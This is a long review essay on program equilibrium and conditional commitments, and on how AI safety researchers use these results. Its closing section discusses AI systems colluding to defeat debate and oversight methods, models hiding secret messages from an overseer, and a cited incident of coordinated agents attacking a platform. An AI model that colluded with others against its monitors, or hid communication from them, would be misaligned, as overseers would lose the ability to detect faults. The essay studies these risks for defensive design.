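This paper is the clearest sign that people who build blockchains know the theory. It relates their work to research on agents that commit to source code and simulate each other, and proposes blockchains as a place to test how well AI agents coordinate when real money is at stake. But it sets out a research agenda, and doesn't credit the theory with the design of any existing system. It mainly applies lessons from blockchains to the theory. Models of cooperation tend to assume that commitments are secure, but the paper argues that mediators can collude, take bribes or exploit what they see. It also notes that most working systems look for cheating and punish it afterwards, which fails if the gain from cheating is large enough, as in one exploit that caused a loss of $20 million.

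The alternative is a cryptographic proof that a program ran as promised. In 2023 such proofs were possible for neural networks about the size of GPT-2, an early language model, but producing them made the networks 10 to 20 times slower to run.

### Conditioning on moves instead of code

*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) cites program equilibrium as a forerunner of its proposal and simplifies the idea. A program in Tennenholtz's game has to respond to infinitely many possible programs, whereas each player in the simpler game commits to a "reaction function", which responds only to what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma there are four of these: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player's move, or do the opposite.

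Each player would put their reaction function and a deposit into a contract. A coordinating contract would then look for a combination of moves consistent with everyone's reaction functions, make the payments and return any unused money. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if both players commit to matching each other's move. If the row player switches to always defecting, the only consistent combination is mutual defection, and the row player gets 1 instead of 3.

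This avoids CliqueBot's sensitivity to wording, because a contract never reads another's code, but the commitments don't always determine a single outcome. If both players commit to matching the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their commitments. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of commitments by the consistent outcome they like best, but somebody would have to program the coordinating contract to choose that outcome. If one player commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no combination of moves is consistent. Gudmundsson and Hougaard rank this case below every other result, and acknowledge that the ranking is a convention.

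With two players, the equilibrium outcomes are those that give each player at least what they could guarantee themselves, a result similar to Tennenholtz's folk theorem. With four or more players, or three players who each have at least three moves, every outcome is possible in equilibrium, including terrible ones. Gudmundsson and Hougaard therefore focus on "safe" reactions, which never leave a player with less than they could have guaranteed. Matching is safe in the prisoner's dilemma because it always gives a payoff of 3 or 1.

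Their most practical suggestion concerns shared investments, where everyone benefits from each contribution but would prefer others to pay. Each player commits to investing the average of what the others invest, rounded down. If one of three players refuses to contribute, the remaining two must each invest half of what the other invests, rounded down, which is possible only if both invest nothing. If they rounded up, each could end up investing 1, and the third player would benefit without contributing.

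Here the theory did help shape a design, though so far it is only a sketch. The design keeps the idea of conditional commitment but deliberately leaves out the part in which programs respond to each other's programs.

### Price-matching promises

Shops made conditional commitments long before blockchains existed. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that offers a product for $500 and promises to match any competitor's price.

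Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them nothing, to 100 customers who will each pay up to $500. If both charge $500, they split the customers and take $25,000 each. Without price matching, a shop that cuts its price to $490 attracts everyone and takes $49,000. If the other shop has promised to match, both charge $490 and take $24,500 each, so the price cut doesn't pay. The two shops are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the promise lets them cooperate at their customers' expense. Kalai and colleagues cite work from 1986 showing that when every seller promises to match, charging the monopoly price becomes a dominant strategy.

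Other promises cannot both be kept. If two shops each advertise a price of $500 but promise to undercut any competitor by $50, each price would have to be $50 below the other. Kalai and colleagues solve this by having each commitment respond to the other side's commitment rather than to the resulting action. An advertisement then consists of a posted price and a rule for responding to the other shop's posted price. Two shops that both post $500 and undercut the other's posted price by $50 will each charge $450.

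Rules that respond to rules in this way always produce a definite result, which reaction functions can't guarantee.

The commitments needn't be written down. In another of their examples, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma and can each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. If the lawyers know each other's types, hiring a flexible one is never worse than any other choice and sometimes better, so both spouses hire one and the lawyers settle amicably. A flexible lawyer works like CliqueBot, except that the other side relies on the lawyer's professional reputation instead of reading source code.

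The commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues covers every two-player game with finitely many moves. They construct a set of conditional commitments under which the equilibria include every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least their threat point. The theorem goes further than Tennenholtz's because it includes payoffs that players can reach only by coordinating their random choices. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. Players who randomise independently with the same odds can average at most 3.125 each, but they could average 5 each by tossing a coin to decide who gives way.

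The players can build the coin toss into their commitments. For example, each attaches a random 0 or 1, and Row gives way if the numbers match, while Column gives way if they differ. Neither player can influence the odds as long as the other's number is random. Each can also make no commitment and play the original game, so neither has to trust the arrangement to take part.

The paper describes its devices as mathematical constructs that "may not be 'natural' in real life applications". Price matching satisfies the assumptions only roughly. The promise is public, and it is binding as far as the law and the shop's reputation make it so, but it normally responds to the competitor's price, not to the competitor's own promise. The practice is also older than the theorem, so the theorem describes it but did not inspire it.

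### Pricing algorithms, trading and auctions

Many sellers now leave pricing to software. *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016) models firms that commit to pricing algorithms for a while. Competitors may learn how a firm's algorithm works, and each firm occasionally has a chance to replace its own. Salcedo concludes that, for certain ranges of the model's parameters, the algorithms inevitably lead to collusion.

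An example in Salcedo's slides uses a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, where cooperating means charging a high price. Firm 1's algorithm plays tit for tat, and Firm 2 gets a chance to choose a new algorithm. If Firm 2 charges the low price, Firm 1's algorithm soon does too, and each firm earns 1 a day. If Firm 2 charges the high price, each earns 2. Firm 2 therefore prefers the high price if it has worked out how Firm 1's algorithm responds and doesn't expect Firm 1 to replace it soon.

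In this model, a firm can see its rival's algorithm only after a delay, and each algorithm is binding only until the next revision. The algorithms respond to the rival's prices, not its code. Between revisions, a firm studies its rival's algorithm and writes a response. Language models did the same in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment once they could see the opponent's previous program. The cooperation comes from repeated dealings, as in ordinary theories of collusion.

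Firms may be able to raise prices without seeing each other's code. Xu's *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals* models two competitors that both set prices by a fixed rule. When one switches to an algorithm that learns by trial and error, both firms' prices rise or stay the same, in theory and in simulations. Neither Salcedo's model nor Xu's shows that real companies decode each other's algorithms.

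Oesterheld explained to Filan that financial trading is a poor fit for program equilibrium, even though programs already make decisions on both sides. Trading is usually close to a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Two trading programs therefore have little to gain by cooperating, and a firm that published its code would mostly be helping competitors to exploit it. Program equilibrium gives players a reason to be transparent only when both could do better than they would by acting alone.

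Auctions, such as a government's sale of broadcasting frequencies, are usually transparent only on the seller's side. Oesterheld compares this one-sided transparency to a Stackelberg game and notes that economists have studied it far more than mutual transparency. Auction design draws heavily on game theory, but not on work on program equilibrium.

Even on the transparent side, publishing the rule doesn't make it binding. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so if the bids are $100 and $60, the winner should pay $60. Sun and colleagues mention that an auctioneer who sees the bids first can add a fake one. If the fake bid is $99, the winner pays $99, though the auctioneer appears to have followed the published rule.

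### Laws and constitutions as source code

Critch and colleagues make the broadest claim about existing systems. They treat an institution's bylaws, policies and culture as its source code, and suggest that two institutions could cooperate in the same way as two DupocBots. Their illustration is a "cooperative affidavit", which representatives of both institutions sign after inspecting each other thoroughly. It argues as follows:

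1. This document and the attached inspection records amount to a prediction that Institutions A and B will cooperate.
2. Members of both institutions can read and understand the document, so they can tell that the other institution will cooperate.
3. Each institution's policies and culture lead it to cooperate once it concludes that the other will.
4. Therefore, both will cooperate.

The argument is circular, like the one by which two DupocBots cooperate, but the bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that such arguments can be valid. The affidavit isn't a contract, and nobody enforces it. Nearly all the work is in making the third statement true and producing records that prove it to the other side.

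The comparison between programs and real institutions is weakest on transparency. Inspectors can read an institution's rules, interview staff and look at past decisions, but they can't examine everything that will affect its next decision. At best they can conclude that it will probably cooperate. Critch and colleagues respond with a probabilistic version of DupocBot. If it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with at least a certain probability, it cooperates with that probability itself. When the probability is 90%, two copies with large enough proof budgets both cooperate at least 80% of the time. But the programs still have to prove something exact about each other's code, and an inspection report isn't enough for such a proof.

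An institution's rules are also less binding than a program's code. Boards amend bylaws, governments change, and officials use their discretion. If leaders could decide to defect without changing anything the inspectors see, the institutions would be in the situation Duclaux and colleagues analysed, in which no cooperation between programs survives in equilibrium.

Oesterheld is more sympathetic to the comparison. He told Filan that governments have constitutions and laws they must follow, and that one government could in principle learn about another by looking up all its employees on social media. He described a policy such as "We don't negotiate with terrorists" as something like a line in a country's source code. That policy is public and meant to be binding, but it depends on the other side's actions, not its rules.

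Critch and colleagues also argue that players who understand each other well enough to reach a Nash equilibrium in a single round could often use that understanding to reveal commitments and do better. To play their part, players need some reason to expect the others to play theirs, which usually requires discussion or a mediator. The argument applies best when players gain that confidence by examining how the others make decisions, but they often gain it in other ways. For example, drivers in a new country know which side of the road others will use without knowing how those drivers think, and this knowledge doesn't let them verify a conditional commitment.

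The evidence that Critch and colleagues cite concerns self-fulfilling prophecies in general, such as teachers' expectations that change how pupils perform and currency crises that happen because investors expect them. None of these prophecies requires anyone to read anyone else's rules. Critch and colleagues also quote the economist Paul Krugman, who thought the currency crises of the 1990s were weaker evidence than some researchers had claimed, because it is very hard to tell a crisis that need not have happened from one that reasonable worries made inevitable.

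*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists several well-known explanations for cooperation between institutions that don't involve mutual inspection. Institutions can make a game repeat or link it to other games, as the World Trade Organization does in trade negotiations. They can also change the payoffs through outside incentives or make conditional promises binding. Convincing evidence for the source-code account would be a case in which two institutions read each other's rules and then cooperated in a one-off deal, with no court to enforce it and no future business at risk. Critch and colleagues don't offer such a case, and no institution seems to have signed a cooperative affidavit.

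## How AI safety researchers have used the results

AI safety researchers have drawn on the theorems more than the designers of any market, blockchain or institution have. They have mostly used them to decide what to study. They first asked how a rational agent should make decisions, and later how AI systems with different owners could cooperate. Recently, some have begun to ask how to stop AI systems from cooperating.

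### Where Löbian cooperation came from

Barasz and colleagues were working on decision theory, not trying to build software that cooperates. They compared the open-source prisoner's dilemma to Newcomb's problem, in which someone who is very good at predicting people offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. According to causal decision theory, you should take both, because your choice can't change what is already inside, but people who do so usually leave with $1,000.

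In the open-source game, the opponent's program is the predictor. A player who always defects, because defecting is better whatever the opponent does, gets 1 against FairBot instead of 3. Philosophers had proposed alternatives to the standard decision theories that would do better in such cases, and these proposals inspired the paper. FairBot and PrudentBot were precisely defined examples of agents that get the better outcome without having to face a copy of themselves. The paper says its theorems do not show that a more advanced decision theory is practical and are "only a demonstration that it is possible".

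It is less clear why anyone thought of using Löb's theorem, which is fairly obscure. Filan has a theory, which he said he hadn't heard any of the authors confirm. Researchers around MIRI were already worrying about a problem they called the Löbian obstacle, or "Löbstacle", which concerns a program that wants to write its own successor:

1. The program acts only when it can prove that an action is good, and it wants a successor that follows the same rule.
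2. To trust the successor, it must prove that whatever the successor proves to be good really is good.
3. By Löb's theorem, it can prove "if this is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove.
4. It would therefore have to check each of the successor's actions itself, which leaves little reason to write a successor.

Filan guesses that this problem put Löb's theorem on everyone's mind. He recalled a few years in Berkeley when somebody would explain the theorem to you every couple of weeks. His guess is plausible, but the 2013 workshop can't be the whole explanation, because a LessWrong post had already described the program now called FairBot in 2010.

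### A place on the cooperative AI agenda

Andrew Critch and David Krueger included the subject in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long list of research directions. They noted that classical game theory leaves out the relationship between an AI system and whoever oversees its source code. They wanted to know which equilibria would arise between advanced AI systems that can read each other's source code, and between such systems and people.

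Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, make a fuller case. They begin with an example of why it isn't enough to give each AI system good goals. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the lower level. Each agent cares about the quality of the service, but the one that chooses the lower level also gets a bonus of 4, which is split if they choose the same level. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, so the other has a reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, the worst possible service, although both agents wanted a good one.

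Reading each other's code is one of several remedies that Conitzer and Oesterheld consider. Their example is two charitable funds, each run by an AI system and each with its last $10,000 to give away, so that neither can expect future dealings. Both funds value fighting climate change at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar and doesn't care about the other town. In thousands of units, the payoffs are:

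| | Fund 2 gives to climate | Fund 2 gives locally |
|---|---|---|
| Fund 1 gives to climate | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| Fund 1 gives locally | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

The funds face a prisoner's dilemma, and they could cooperate by using programs that read each other's code. But Conitzer and Oesterheld think CliqueBot would have little practical use here, since each fund's software would probably contain code for its own causes.

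Conitzer and Oesterheld mainly ask for a theory of how the agents themselves should reason, whereas in a program equilibrium the designers do the reasoning and the program only follows its instructions. They would like a learning system that "figures out on its own" that it can use something like the ε-grounded FairBot. Hutter's experiments, which they cite, had already shown that standard learning methods tend to arrive at mutual defection instead.

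Several institutions now support this work. Conitzer directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, and Oesterheld is its assistant director. Conitzer (2023) said in a talk that the lab is especially interested in "tragedies of algorithmic interaction". According to its acknowledgments, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* received funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation and others, and Emery Cooper began the project at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. The number of people and funders involved is small. Oesterheld told Filan that most game theorists find the setting strange because humans can't read each other's source code.

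The plainest assessment of the theory's use so far is in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Lewis Hammond and 43 co-authors. It discusses "mutual simulation and transparency" in one paragraph at the end of a section on trust. Hammond and his co-authors write that mutual transparency can in theory build trust and lead to better outcomes, but that it "has yet to find practical applications". They ask for research to "design and implement tractable versions of these methods". Some of the co-authors have worked on the theory themselves, including Conitzer, Oesterheld and Michael Dennis, who wrote the paper on institutions with Critch and Russell.

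Hammond and colleagues also worry more than most earlier researchers about how binding commitments could be misused. For example, a hacker who can credibly promise to restore a victim's files has a better chance of collecting a ransom. They therefore recommend work on alternatives that are harder to misuse, such as identifiers for AI agents, which would let them build reputations.

### A literal model or a metaphor

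Researchers who value the theory do so for different reasons. Oesterheld told Filan that program games are "quite a literal direct model" of one way that AI systems could interact. For example, if two charities use AI systems to allocate their donations, each can publish its system's code and announce that it runs that code. They are then playing the game that Tennenholtz described. On this reading, the theory is ahead of its time, and its importance depends on how many decisions people hand over to AI systems whose code they disclose.

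Filan reads the proof-based work more loosely, as a model of agents with "good beliefs about each other that may or may not be exactly proofs". Oesterheld agreed, and called this a more metaphorical way to look at it. His two views are consistent because he takes the program game literally and the proofs as a stand-in for something less exact.

The literal reading depends on owners disclosing code that other programs can analyse. The metaphorical reading doesn't, but it does depend on something like Löb's theorem holding for uncertain beliefs. Filan said that it may or may not hold, and the work on Payor's lemma hasn't settled this. Until someone settles it, the metaphor is a reason to study well-informed agents, but not a basis for predicting how they will behave.

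DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) suggest a more modest role in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of their paper on private information. They offer their results as an upper limit on cooperation. An engineer could compare a real system with that limit and look for what keeps the system from cooperating more. This use doesn't depend on anyone publishing an agent's code.

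### Proving things about neural networks

The most obvious objection, that such proofs may not be possible for realistic programs, comes from people who work on the theory. Oesterheld told Filan how much he liked the proof-based results, then asked, "What programs can one really prove things about?" Duclaux and colleagues, who have proved more of these results than anyone, write that much remains to be done to close the gap between their toy programs and large neural networks.

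The usual proposal for agents that can't be inspected is to simulate them instead. Hammond and colleagues point out that people can run such a system repeatedly on different inputs before they rely on it. This fails if the system can tell a simulation from a real interaction.

Conitzer and Oesterheld show how simulations can deter harmful behavior when an AI agent can't tell whether it is in one. Suppose a trading strategy harms the market, but regulators can't detect it on a real exchange. They could place copies of the trading agents in a simulated exchange, where detection is easier, and charge the owners real fines. If the strategy earns $1,000 on the real exchange and costs $5,000 in the simulated one, an agent that thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being in the simulation expects to lose $200 by using the strategy (0.2 × 5,000 − 0.8 × 1,000), so it avoids the strategy in both places.

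The agent then needs a way to estimate that chance. Suppose that an opponent flips a coin, simulates the agent once if it lands heads, and then plays the real match in either case. When the agent is about to move, it could put the probability that the coin landed tails at 1/2, because the coin is fair. It could also put it at 1/3, because two coin flips give on average three occasions on which the agent has to move (one after tails, two after heads), and only one of the three follows tails. Philosophers still disagree about which answer is right, in a debate about a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. To a first approximation, agents that use causal decision theory make good decisions with 1/3, and those that use evidential decision theory make good decisions with 1/2. Conitzer and Oesterheld therefore want a theory that covers both the designer who chooses a program and the program that has to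 estimate whether it is being simulated.

### Persuading owners to disclose

Owners may also prefer to keep their systems secret. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency "a strong descriptive assumption". Oesterheld accepts that an owner can deploy a system without revealing how it works, in which case the theory doesn't apply.

He and Conitzer reply that some owners will have other reasons to publish. Donors may insist on it, or a fund may hope that outsiders will find bugs in its software. The prospect of cooperation is a further reason, since a fund that publishes its code could get 40 instead of 30 in the example above, though only if the other fund publishes too. This argument is much stronger for charities than for companies whose products are their models.

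DiGiovanni and Clifton partly address the worry that disclosure exposes secrets. Their conditional disclosure protects facts such as a country's weak point, but the agents must already be able to read each other's commitments, so it doesn't help an owner who wants to hide the decision rule itself. Hammond and colleagues suggest cryptography for that problem, because it could let outsiders check what an agent is running without seeing everything about it.

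### Too many equilibria

Even with better proofs and full disclosure, the players would still have to choose among many possible deals. Conitzer and Oesterheld think researchers must face this problem "head-on rather than sidestep it", because agents that each hold out for a slightly better equilibrium may end up with none.

The economists Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes made a related criticism. As DiGiovanni and Clifton summarise it, the programs in the folk theorems are not robust to new contracts. FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot are robust to differences in wording, but not to differences over terms, such as how often each player should cooperate.

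One response is to make disagreement less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the players' instructions that leaves nobody worse off, whatever their programs would otherwise have done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni and co-authors, applies the idea to programs that read each other. As a rough illustration, in the case where Row's program insists on an even split and Column's insists on better terms, both players get 1. If both programs also contained a clause telling them to cooperate half the time when they can't agree, each player would average 2.25. The designers would have to choose the clause carefully, since a milder penalty for disagreement could tempt players to demand more. The clause also wouldn't resolve who is right about the terms.

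Conitzer and Oesterheld also reply that AI developers have an advantage over economists, because they can try to steer their systems towards a good equilibrium before anyone deploys them. An economist studying a market has to predict which equilibrium people will reach. But steering requires developers to talk to each other, and the theory of robust cooperation was meant for people who haven't communicated.

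### When cooperation is the danger

All of this work assumes that cooperation between AI systems is desirable. Duclaux and colleagues start from the opposite assumption in their November 2026 paper, which concerns safety methods that set AI systems against each other. In debate, for instance, two models argue before a judge, and each is supposed to expose the other's mistakes. In oversight, one model checks another's work. These methods fail if the models collude, meaning that they cooperate to further their own goals at the expense of the method's purpose.

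Suppose that two AI systems check each other's work and both have cut corners. Each can report the other or stay silent. Reporting earns a reward, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. With the usual payoffs:

| | Second system stays silent | Second system reports |
|---|---|---|
| First system stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First system reports | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the designers want both players to defect. DupocBot can collude with a system that different people wrote, and that system can't exploit it. Those properties made DupocBot attractive before, but here they are drawbacks.

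The paper cites as motivation the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Those agents, however, coordinated by exchanging messages, not by proving things about each other's code.

Earlier papers raised the same worry. In a footnote, Conitzer and Oesterheld mentioned price-fixing by algorithms and safety methods that depend on competition between AI systems, and noted that researchers could study the same questions to prevent cooperation. Hammond and colleagues asked for tests of which safety methods are most vulnerable to collusion. Duclaux and colleagues add a way to treat transparency as something a designer can reduce. In their simulations, cooperation disappeared when the programs knew too little about each other.

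An appendix to their paper contains a more useful result for designers than the simulations. It covers matches in which only one player can change its move without looking different to the opponent. The authors prove that in equilibrium that player's move must be the best reply to the opponent's move. (As in their main theorem, players don't choose their programs at random.) Applied to the example, this means that designers need to hide only one side:

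1. Suppose that the first system can read the second, but the second can learn nothing about the first.
2. The first system can switch from silence to reporting without the second noticing. Reporting is always better for it, so in equilibrium it reports.
3. The second system then gets 0 by staying silent. It could get at least 1 by always reporting, so in equilibrium it reports too.

An overseer could therefore inspect another AI system as closely as needed without making collusion possible, provided the other system couldn't inspect the overseer. Designers who limited transparency in both directions would also limit what their overseer could find out.

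The result covers a single round between systems that can't communicate and don't expect to meet again. It also assumes that the second system knows nothing about the first, which is difficult to arrange if the same company trained both. Several of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated simply because a prompt told them that the other agent was similar. Hiding code also wouldn't prevent collusion that doesn't depend on seeing it. Hammond and colleagues cite studies of apparent collusion by pricing software in the German petrol market and on a large online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands. They also describe an experiment in which GPT-4 got secret messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.
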